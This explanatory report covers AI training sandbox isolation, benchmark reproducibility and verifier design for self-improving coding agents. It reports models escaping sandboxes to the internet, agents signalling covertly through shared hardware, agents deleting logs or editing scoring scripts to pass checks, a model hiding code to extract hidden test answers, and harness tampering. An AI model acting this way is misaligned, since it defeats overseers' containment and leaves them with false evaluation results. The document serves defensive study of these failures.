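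The work delayed OpenAI's training runs. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. In mid-August many jobs involving its next model, Astra, were still waiting to move to the stricter environment, and safety research was due to move first. OpenAI gave no figure for the total cost, so another company can't use its experience to set a budget.

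In October OpenAI went further and announced that it would train its most advanced models without live internet access. It had paused training for eleven days after a model reached the internet through a misconfigured service, and resumed on October 1. Models still have to learn to browse, so OpenAI built what it calls an "offline world". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes this as a store of indexed and cached web pages, which agents can explore with ordinary browsers and tools without touching a live site. They can communicate only with authorised agents.

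Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that full isolation was worth the trouble. InfoCom reports his argument that cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, and that a company acting alone might not gain enough safety to justify this. According to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*, OpenAI avoided such a move by letting its researchers continue to run experiments remotely while keeping the models offline. Anthropic had cut internet access from all its internal evaluations two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, which weakens the objection about acting alone.

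The compromise leaves some connections open because operating and monitoring the experiments requires them, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). The article lists the layers around the models, including restricted containers, lightweight virtual machines, identity controls, traffic filters and a segmented network. After July, OpenAI kept links for metrics, logging and authentication. Its own test agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard. The company has since patched the flaws and tightened the network rules. Reviewers can easily overlook a logging service because it exists to help the operators, but it accepts data from every sandbox and often sends it elsewhere.

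OpenAI found these weaknesses by red-teaming, or attacking its own systems to find flaws. Diario TI explains that teams of its most capable cyber models worked on isolated copies of the infrastructure, with access to the code and configuration details. Their goals included reaching an outside server and crossing internal boundaries. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the teams had found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit or that the monitors would detect. The statement also reports escapes from virtual machines, so even the strongest layer of isolation on a single machine needs another behind it.

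The agents also exchanged information through the hardware that their sandboxes shared. They needed neither a network connection nor a shared writable file, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. OpenAI responded partly by having its monitors look for signs of collaboration. Running tasks on separate machines is more reliable when they must have no contact at all, but it leaves some capacity idle.

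A boundary that holds against today's model may not hold against the next one, so the tests have to continue. OpenAI now reserves computing power for constant red-teaming and uses the results in the safety cases used to decide whether a training run may proceed. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI advises other developers to attack the sandbox and the perimeter with saved versions of the model still in training, and to attack every service the model could touch, including the web cache. The cache is a shared service, so it would recreate the problem of July if agents could write to it.

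Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. METR and Redwood Research found several other vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026. OpenAI told them it had patched all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that neither organisation had verified the fixes. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the July incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone for its most capable models.

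### Judging a sandbox

Most of the following checks need only a test script and two empty sandboxes. The fourth needs a few hours with a network diagram and then a proper attack exercise.

1. The network denies everything by default. The script starts in a fresh sandbox and tries to contact a public website, a neighbouring sandbox and several internal services that aren't on the approved list. Every attempt should fail and leave a line in the log. A list of forbidden addresses doesn't meet this standard, because it permits whatever its author forgot.

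2. Credentials are short-lived and narrow. The coding agent's key should allow calls to one model for one task. A tester copies the key, waits until the task has ended and tries to use it from another machine. If it still works, a leaked transcript could give someone access for months.

3. Sandboxes share no service that they can write to. The script stores a harmless marker wherever the first sandbox has permission to write, including logs, caches and the results database, and then looks for it from the second. Results still have to leave the sandbox somehow, so each one should send them through a channel that no other sandbox can read.

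4. One compromise isn't enough to get out. For each component, including the package store and the logging system, an engineer assumes that an attacker controls it completely and lists what it can then reach. If the list includes the internet or the registry, the design needs another barrier. Red-teamers should then start with control of that component and test whether the barrier holds.

5. The configuration passes a test before each run. The scheduler repeats the first three checks on the exact settings that the run will use, and refuses to start the run if any check fails or can't finish. A check that passed last month proves little, because someone may have changed the firewall since. The registry should store the hash of the tested settings with the run's results, so that an engineer who finds a gap later can list every candidate that ran with it.

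## Making benchmark results reproducible

The sandbox settings and many other details of a test can also raise or lower a candidate's score. If the current coding agent solves 200 of the 400 tasks and a candidate solves 212, the company needs to know whether the candidate is better or the two tests were run differently.

### Fixing the test

The registry's manifest already records the candidate's side of a test, including the model's weights and sampling settings. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by calculating a probability for every possible next token. Sampling settings such as temperature determine how the software picks one. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable ones more often.

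The test needs its own manifest, which might look like this:

```
TEST MANIFEST (hashed; identity 52d8)
task set           0c9e   400 tasks, one attempt at each
scoring harness    a41b   hands out tasks, collects answers
scoring code       6fe2   runs each task's hidden tests
test image         19fd   compilers and libraries, exact versions
time limit                45 minutes per task
memory                    4 GB guaranteed; process stopped at 12 GB
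hardware                  processor type, GPU type, server software
crash rule                void the attempt and repeat it, twice at most
```

Each result includes identifiers for the candidate version and the test. If two results come from different tests, the company has to rerun one version on the other's test before comparing them.

The list of tasks can also differ between runs without anyone noticing. Epoch AI reported in December 2025 that, because of infrastructure problems, OpenAI had tested two of its models on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a screened version of SWE-bench. An agent that solves 334 of 477 tasks scores 70.0%, but only 66.8% if the missing 23 count as failures.

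The effect of a time limit depends on the hardware. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the settings for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The settings fix the versions of eight Python libraries, cap each attempt at a million tokens and stop any piece of code after 30 seconds. A faster machine can do more computation in 30 seconds, so the manifest also needs the hardware row.

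### Repeating a run exactly

Even if both manifests match, a second run will probably produce different transcripts. Reproducing a result is a weaker requirement than repeating the run token for token. The second score should differ from the first by no more than chance would explain.

A model can give different answers to the same request even at temperature zero, which removes the random choice of tokens. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports sending an open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

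The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model server processes requests in batches, and its software may split up long sums differently for different batch sizes, so the answer to one request can depend on how busy the server is. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and every later token can then change too. Thinking Machines showed that the calculations a model normally uses to produce text give identical results when the batch is the same. This is evidence against the explanation many engineers had given, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order.

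The fix is to do each sum in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, a first version of the fix raised the time for 1,000 short requests from 26 seconds to 55. A faster version took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than without the fix, though the company had put little effort into optimising it. The fix doesn't cover changes of hardware or software. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the GPUs can alter a model's responses and its accuracy.

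Exact repeats help engineers find bugs by letting them replay a failure as often as they like, but repeating a run exactly doesn't make its score more accurate. A candidate that scored well by luck will get the same score every time, and a small edit to its prompt could change the steps it takes in every attempt.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't reduce the noise. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve configurations of coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the spread was no smaller at temperature zero. One agent's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at that setting, so using it would also have understated what the agent could do. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning matched for 93 tokens and then differed in a few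 words. That led to different first searches of the code, and only one run fixed the bug.

### The error in one score

The 400 tasks are a sample of all the repair jobs that customers might bring, so the score is an estimate of the agent's success rate on those jobs. If an agent solves a fraction *p* of *n* unrelated tasks, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The current agent solves half of the 400 tasks, so its standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/400) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. About 95% of such estimates fall within two standard errors of the true value, so a score of 50% is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 45% to 55%.

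If the company tested the old and new versions on different sets of 400 tasks, both errors would count, and the standard error of the difference would be √(2.5² + 2.5²) = 3.5 points, so a gain of less than 7 points could easily be luck.

Running both versions on the same tasks measures the difference between them much more precisely. Suppose the new version solves 26 tasks that the old one failed, and fails 10 that the old one solved. The net gain is 16 tasks, or 4 points. The standard error depends mainly on the 36 tasks where the results differ, and is √(36 − 16²/400)/400, or 1.5 points. The gain is 2.7 standard errors, which is strong evidence for a single planned comparison. With separate task sets, the same gain would be just over one standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore recommends that developers report the difference between two models question by question,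 with its own standard error. With 64 candidates a week, some will pass this test by luck, so picking the best one requires a stricter standard.

The auditor's figures from the registry example show why testing both versions on the same tasks helps so much. When the same agent ran twice, 30 of the 400 tasks changed between solved and unsolved. If an agent solves task *i* with probability *pᵢ*, the result changes between two runs with probability 2*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). These probabilities add up to about 30, and the variance of the number solved in one run is half that, about 15. The standard deviation is √15 = 3.9 tasks, or 1.0 point. The rest of the 2.5-point error, about 2.3 points (variances add, so 1.0² + 2.3² ≈ 2.5²), comes from which tasks happen to be in the set. Most of that part is the same for both versions, so it cancels when the company subtracts one score from the other.

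Repeated runs reduce only the 1.0-point part of the standard error. Five runs of the 400 tasks lower the standard error of a score from 2.5 points to 2.3. An engineer who treated them as 2,000 separate tasks would get 1.1 points and trust the score far too much. The software library *evalci* (2026) accounts for repeated attempts at the same task. According to its documentation, correct standard errors can be more than three times as large as those from the usual calculation. Tasks from the same project cause a similar problem, because an agent that misunderstands the project may fail all of them.

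Repeated runs are more useful for comparisons on a fixed set of tasks. With the typical run-to-run variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, a team needs nine runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gain, and 36 runs for a 1-point gain. Running all 64 candidates nine times would take 230,400 task attempts a week, so the company would have to limit repeated runs to the few most promising candidates.

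An average can also hide how consistent an agent is. One agent in the same study solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. Customers who get one attempt would notice if a candidate became more consistent, even if its average stayed the same.

A team can check its whole evaluation setup by repeatedly comparing the current version with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test. If a method with a 5% false-alarm rate finds a difference in much more than 5% of these comparisons, either the standard errors are too small or something outside the manifest is changing.

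### Memory limits

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured how much hardware limits affect benchmark scores. Anthropic's engineers had found that their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, didn't match the public leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, mostly unrelated to the model's ability. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system stopped any container as soon as it exceeded those amounts, while the leaderboard's system let containers exceed them briefly.

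The engineers then ran the same Claude model with the same harness under six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the score rose by 6 points.

Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra resources prevented crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the agents began to solve more tasks because they could use methods that needed more resources. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large collection of data-science packages. This worked with generous limits, but with tight ones the container ran out of memory before the agent had written any code. A model that wrote the calculation itself could pass under either limit.

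The recommended remedy is to set two memory levels for each task, a guaranteed amount and a higher limit at which the container stops, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. The 4 GB and 12 GB in the test manifest follow this pattern. Extra memory had a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where five times as much added 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard leads of under 3 points unless the test set-ups are documented and match. Its engineers also saw scores vary with the time of day but didn't measure this formally, so the company should run the old and new versions at the same time.

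### Two harnesses, two scores

The harness can affect a benchmark score far more than the hardware does. In September 2026 the benchmark organisation ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores under two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

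| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different harnesses and different effort settings. Changing only the harness changed the score by 36 points at maximum effort and 45 points at high effort.

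According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people soon compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison was misleading because only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web had made the same mistake in its own coverage. Astra's best score on the Standard harness was 62.7%, still a very large gain.

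OpenAI had already complained about this harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which explains that the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. Fixing both problems raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI wants evaluators to use the settings that its customers get, while ARC Prize wants one minimal interface so that it can compare models from different developers. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score with labels.

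OpenAI's approach fits the invented company better because customers will use the agent together with its harness. The agent's harness is also one of the parts the loop is meant to improve, so a gain from better memory handling is a real gain. The scoring harness, however, has to stay the same for every candidate.

### Faulty tests

A test can be repeatable and still be wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because one of the company's models had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of those audited, even though experts had screened the whole benchmark in 2024.

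The most common fault was a test that required one particular implementation. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. Other tests checked for features outside the task description. In one case, the description covered one bug, but the tests covered three.

About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. The audit doesn't include a fault rate for the other 362 tasks, where tests may be too easy to pass.

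OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken, while software engineers judged 249 to be. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. The best models had scored 80.3% on the same tasks, failing fewer than 20%, so about a third or more of the broken tasks must have counted as solved. Some of these had tests that missed incomplete fixes.

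The Decoder suggests that the first audit may have had a commercial motive, since contamination can make a competitor's model look better. This motive is less likely to be the whole explanation because OpenAI later criticized the replacement it had recommended.

Mathematics benchmarks have the same problem. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, after a human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, for a total of 42%.

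The invented company can look for such faults with two checks that take little work. An engineer writes a correct solution to a task in a different style from the reference solution, which the tests should accept, and a subtly wrong solution, which they should reject. The engineer should start with tasks that no version has solved, then check any that a weak version unexpectedly solved.

### Contamination and worn-out tasks

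A benchmark is contaminated if a model has seen its tasks or answers in training. OpenAI began to suspect this of SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that reviewers considered almost impossible. To check, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce fixes or exact details of some tasks from memory. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word.

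An agent can also find the answer during the test. Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent, reported in 2026 that in 63% of its successful SWE-bench Pro attempts, Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix, for example from the project's saved history or the internet, rather than working it out. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The fall is much smaller than the share of retrieved fixes, so the model could apparently have solved most of those tasks without retrieving the fix. Some of the fall may come from losing access to legitimate documentation.

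Private tasks are the main defence against both issues. Epoch AI has published only twelve FrontierMath problems and scores models on the rest. But OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of its problems, so those are less private for OpenAI's models than for others.

In an improvement loop, the 400 tasks stop being a good measure of the agent's general ability, even if they are never leaked outside the company. The proposing agents work from logs of failures on those tasks, so the agent's score on them will rise faster than its general ability. The Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot scores showed this kind of gap. The company therefore needs a held-out set of perhaps 100 more tasks whose logs no proposing agent can read.

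A held-out set also becomes less reliable with use. Every time the company uses its result to keep or drop a change, it favours changes that happen to suit those 100 tasks. After a year of such decisions, the tasks have helped to shape the agent, even though no agent has read them. Detailed feedback speeds this up, because a list of which tasks the agent passed reveals up to 100 yes-or-no facts, compared with one for a single verdict.

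To keep the held-out set reliable for longer, the company can run it only on candidates close to release, return only pass or fail, and log every use. It can check the set's reliability by writing new tasks of the same kind and scoring the current version on both sets. If the agent does clearly better on the old set, the company should move that set into the development tasks. A difference is hard to detect with a small set, because at a score of 50% the standard error on 100 tasks is 5 percentage points.

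### Replacing a saturated benchmark

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. A system that scores 95% on 400 tasks has only 20 failures left, and some of those may be due to faulty tests. Saturation can happen quickly: OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier in September 2026, less than three months after the correction. The company should have the next benchmark audited and ready before the current one is saturated.

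When a company moves to a harder benchmark, the new scores don't continue the old series. An agent that scores 92% on the old tasks and 41% on the harder ones hasn't become worse. To relate the two sets of scores, the company can run five stored versions of the agent, from an early weak one to the current best, on both benchmarks with the same hardware and scoring harness. It then publishes two overlapping series and converts scores between them only within the range that the five versions cover. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a similar change to a public dashboard, for which the center ran every model on the new benchmark in the same set-up.

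Correcting an existing benchmark requires the same care. Epoch AI kept the old version of FrontierMath available. It also scored a selection of earlier models on the corrected problems, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which summarises Epoch AI's posts. Scores went up, but the ranking stayed broadly the same.

If a correction changes only the expected answer, the company only has to run the new scoring code on saved answers. If it changes the wording of a task, the company has to run every version in the series on that task again. It can't rerun a version built on a rented model that the provider has withdrawn, so at least some of the versions that link the two series should run on weights the company stores itself.

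## Keeping the verifier accurate and out of the candidate's reach

An improvement loop keeps whatever its verifier approves, so it can improve an agent only in ways that the verifier can detect. Suppose a company's tests can't tell a real repair from a change that only hides an error message. The loop will keep both, and because hiding an error is usually easier, the false repairs may come to outnumber the real ones. Testing more candidates makes this worse by giving the loop more chances to find the shortcut.

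### Programs, models and people as verifiers

| Verifier | Suitable for | Typical errors | Cost of 25,600 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Results with a checkable form, such as code that must pass tests | Approves wrong answers that the tests miss | A little computing time |
| Model judge | Explanations, plans and other results that tests don't cover | Misses part of its instructions, or favours text written by models | At least 25,600 model calls |
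| Person | Unclear requirements and costly mistakes | Gets tired, overlooks details, disagrees with colleagues | 2,133 hours, at five minutes each |

Human review of every attempt would occupy 53 people full time. The company could instead use automated tests to pass or fail every attempt, a model judge to look for faults the tests miss, and human reviewers to check a random sample. It could also measure the judge against the human verdicts.

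*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes a program check as a deterministic function and a model judge as a function with its own parameters. Changing the judge's model or prompt therefore creates a different verifier, even if the question stays the same. The judge needs a manifest in the registry, as the coding agent does.

### Verifier strength

In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, Wang and Qi (2026) propose a measure of how reliable a loop's verifier is. They work at the software company Uniphore, on a platform that automatically repairs its customers' agents. They define verifier strength as the Matthews correlation between the verifier's verdicts and those of a trusted reference on the same runs, which ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means complete agreement.

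One study tested a model judge on 80 runs of an agent that served simulated airline customers. It compared the judge's verdicts mainly with those of a program that checked whether the airline's database ended up in the right state.

| | Reference passes the run | Reference fails the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge approves | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Judge rejects | 8 | 38 | 46 |
| Total | 38 | 42 | 80 |

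To get the Matthews correlation, multiply the two kinds of correct verdict, subtract the product of the two kinds of error, and divide by the square root of the product of the four totals:

(30 × 38 − 4 × 8) / √(34 × 46 × 38 × 42) = 1,108 / 1,580 = 0.70

The judge's accuracy is 68/80, or 85%, but accuracy can mislead when most runs are good. If a better agent succeeds in 72 of 80 runs, a verifier that approves everything is 90% accurate, although it catches none of the eight failures. Its Matthews correlation counts as zero by convention, because the numerator is 72 × 0 − 8 × 0 and the denominator is also zero when there are no rejections. The numerator is zero whenever a verifier approves the same share of good and bad runs, which means its verdict carries no information about quality.

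The 0.70 figure is imprecise. All four wrong approvals came from repeated runs of one task, and all eight wrong rejections came from two tasks. When Wang and Qi accounted for this clustering, the 95% interval ran from 0.36 to 1.00.

A single score also doesn't distinguish wrong approvals from wrong rejections. A program that compared the agent's actions with a reference list scored 0.67, almost the same as the judge. The program wrongly approved 21% of bad runs and wrongly rejected 12% of good ones, while the judge wrongly approved 10% and wrongly rejected 21%. Only wrong approvals let a harmful change through, so a company should also set a limit on their rate. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is at most 5%, the company has to test the verifier on about 59 bad runs, each from a different task, and the verifier has to reject them all. A verifier that wrongly approves 5% of bad runs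 would reject all 59 with probability 0.95⁵⁹, which is just under 5%.

### A gate that always gave the same score

Uniphore's platform had another model judge that appeared to work but disregarded half of its instructions. This judge scores the diversity of the training set from 0 to 1 before the platform fine-tunes a model, and a low score blocks the training. The examples in a set are derived from a few starting tasks. The judge should score a set higher if it has many starting tasks and lower if one task supplies most of the examples.

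Wang and Qi sent the judge sets with three starting tasks and varied the largest task's share from 33% to 83%. The judge returned 0.250 all 40 times, and it returned the same score after they had deleted every mention of the imbalance. The team had treated the gate as working because it always produced a score and never reported an error.

The same thing happened in 9 of the 37 settings they tested, which differed in judge model, wording, agent and number of starting tasks. All nine used the judge in production, the smallest of the three models. That judge also ran 33 of the 37 settings, so the count alone proves little. But on identical inputs, the scores from both larger models did change with the imbalance. Wang and Qi call the failure "silent gate collapse" and recommend two tests for it:

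1. Delete the signal. An engineer copies a real input, removes the property that the gate should measure, and runs both versions several times. If the scores don't change, the gate isn't measuring the property.
2. Check the settings. For each setting that the gate relies on, an engineer sends a request whose answer would differ if the setting had no effect. Three of Uniphore's settings failed. In one case, the company's own gateway dropped the required output format without any warning.

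Both tests take little compute, and the first took 40 model calls at Uniphore. A team should repeat them after any change to the judge's model, prompt or request format. With a different agent, the same judge responded correctly to sets with three starting tasks but gave a constant score for sets with four, five or eight.

Stating the rule as a number fixed the fault. The new wording required the judge to give a score of at most 0.10 when one task supplied more than half of the examples. The judge did so in 30 of 30 runs, compared with 0 of 30 under the old wording. A rule this exact doesn't need a model, since a short program could calculate each task's share of the examples.

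Wang and Qi also tested whether weaker verifiers choose worse changes. They created verifiers of known strength by randomly flipping a growing share of the reference's verdicts, then let each verifier choose among eight candidates. As strength fell from 1 to 0, the chosen candidate's success rate fell 6.7 points below that of a perfect verifier's choice. The trend wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.23), and it didn't appear in a second set of tasks.

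The experiment was too small to settle the question, with 20 test tasks when it needed about 220. The candidates were also so similar that a perfect verifier's choice was only 6.9 points better than the average candidate, so even a random choice could lose little. A weak verifier is a greater risk in a loop that sometimes produces a very bad candidate.

Their rule for unattended changes therefore requires each platform to measure its verifier and set its own minimum strength, rather than meet a universal one. The platform must also keep the old version so that it can restore it. If either condition is unmet, the platform refuses the change and records why.

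### When agents game the check

Testing a verifier on ordinary runs doesn't show how well it will work against an agent that interferes with it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* includes a side experiment on agents that claim to have used a tool when they haven't. One variant defeated the check for false claims by removing the logging that the check relied on, without fixing the underlying problem. Agents gamed the check more often when they could see the checking functions.

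Hiding those functions helps, but the agent can still alter the log. A better design puts the logging outside the candidate. If the company's tool calls pass through a service that the candidate can't edit, the service can write its own record of which tools ran.

Gaming also makes it harder to measure a model's capability. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent harness. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

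| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several informative long tasks. For a promotion decision, though, the company should count cheating as failure, because customers gain nothing from an agent's ability to exploit a test. It should write this rule down before the test, when nobody yet knows which candidate the rule would benefit. Undetected cheating will still count as success.

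Isolating the verifier doesn't prevent all cheating. *BenchShield* (2026) describes two cases in which an agent got full marks from an isolated verifier. In the first, the agent's submission switched off a check that the verifier depended on. In the second, the agent found the hidden answers in a public repository and converted them into a correct-looking result. The company therefore has to protect the whole path from the task's files to the recorded score, which includes limiting what a submission may contain and what the agent may read.

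*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested two protections, separately and together. Its agents had to improve a machine-learning model and could edit the files in their workspace, including the scoring script. With no protection, a scripted attacker always succeeded both in changing the score and in training on the test data. Scoring with a clean copy of the script from outside the workspace stopped only the score tampering, and blocking access to the test data stopped only the training on it. Using both protections stopped both attacks.

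Ordinary agents that were not told to cheat edited the scoring script in half of the runs. The outside copy kept those edits from affecting the score but added about 25–31% to the running time. The models were small and old, and any edit to the script counted as an attempt to cheat, so the 50% rate is weak evidence of how often a current agent would try.

### Who may change the tests, gates and logs

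The company can list these protections in a table of write permissions. The company's storage accounts have to enforce those permissions, because an instruction in the agent's prompt can't stop a write.

| Part of the loop | What agents may do | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent's prompts, tools, skills and code | Create drafts | Agents, through the usual gates |
| Development tasks | Read them and the failure logs | Evaluation team |
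| Held-out tasks and scoring code | Nothing | Evaluation team, with a second person's approval |
| Gates and thresholds | Read | Release manager, with a second person's approval |
| Results and logs | Submit entries through a one-way channel | Nobody (corrections are new entries) |
| Version status | Read | Gate service, from stored results |
| These permissions | Read | Security team |

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a small implemented system. After a failure, the agent writes a rule for its own future behaviour, and a program outside the agent decides whether the rule becomes permanent. The agent has no tool that can edit the evaluator, the gate, the stored test sessions or the record of promotions.

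Where possible, the gate tests a rule by replaying up to three failed sessions and up to two "protected" sessions in which something had worked. Scores run from 0 to 1. The rule must raise the relevant score by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions, and no measured score in any session may fall by 0.05 or more.

The gate rejected 383 rules after such replays. Of these, 211 fixed the failure that prompted them but damaged something that used to work. An agent that could approve its own rule whenever it fixed the original failure would have kept all 211, which is good evidence for an outside gate even if the agent is honest. The gate replayed at most two protected sessions each time, so it probably missed other damage.

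Scores were higher with the system than without it in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically clear. Tayebati and colleagues didn't test the same rules without the gate, so they can't tell whether the gate caused the gains. In one comparison, the advantage disappeared as the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70, even though each rule had passed the gate.

The evaluator still made errors even though it was out of the agent's reach. During development, the model judges marked the agent down for harmless calls to the harness's own tools, and 14% of the sampled explanations contained this error. Better instructions reduced that share to 0.17%. The design also assumes that the agent won't try to get around the gate, and the Hugging Face incident gives reason to doubt that.

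### Authority when an agent is replaced, copied or restored

The coding agent's own permissions need the same care, because a new version can gain authority that nobody meant to grant. Suppose an agent may spend $100 and the loop replaces it with two improved copies. If each copy inherits the $100 limit, together they can spend $200 without either breaking its own rules. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes this and five similar failures, and a protocol that prevents them.

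| What can go wrong | What the protocol does |
|---|---|
| Two copies each receive the full budget | Divides the unspent budget between them |
| One copy can read private data, another can send data out, and together they leak it | Requires a single version's grant to cover the whole action |
| A copy that was offline keeps permissions since withdrawn from its ancestor | Checks the ancestry before every protected action |
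| A crash during an update leaves the old and new versions both active | Switches one off and the other on in a single database transaction |
| A rollback restores money already spent or a permission since withdrawn | Treats the restored version as new and requires fresh approval |
| A candidate gets approval from an account that it controls | Requires an approver under separate control |

Outside the agent, a ledger records every version's parent, permissions and spending, and a broker checks each protected action against the ledger. Each activation needs its own identifier because a restored version has the same manifest hash as the original, so the hash can't identify a grant of authority.

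Zhu and Wang ran 32 cases through two interfaces, and the protocol gave the expected answer every time, allowing 14 and refusing 18. They wrote the cases themselves, so the test shows that the software follows the protocol but doesn't show that an attacker couldn't bypass it. Their proofs assume that every protected action goes through the broker. The prototype also accepts each caller's identity without verifying it, and the protocol doesn't check whether an approver's judgement was right.

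### Auditing changes to the harness

Permissions can't protect checks in the part of the system that agents are allowed to edit. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) give the example of a long, mostly harmless code change in which two lines replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 before the result is saved. They sort such edits by the stage they affect (running, evaluating, selecting, recording or passing on a version) and by which of seven duties they breach, such as keeping records accurate or including every required test.

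In a test of whether models can spot these edits, GPT-5.6 Sol inserted matching pairs of harmful and harmless edits into real code changes. When shown particular lines and asked whether they were tampering, Claude Opus 5 was right 90.4% of the time. Finding the lines unaided was harder. GPT-5.6 Sol found 86.7% of the harmful edits and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the harmless ones. The much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna found 74.9% and wrongly flagged 6.3%.

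They then used Luna to audit published runs of five systems. Luna flagged tampering in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's iterations and 73.6% of the iterations of its successor, Hyperagents, which can also edit its method of improvement. The lowest rate was 18.3%, for AFlow, which searches for better workflows.

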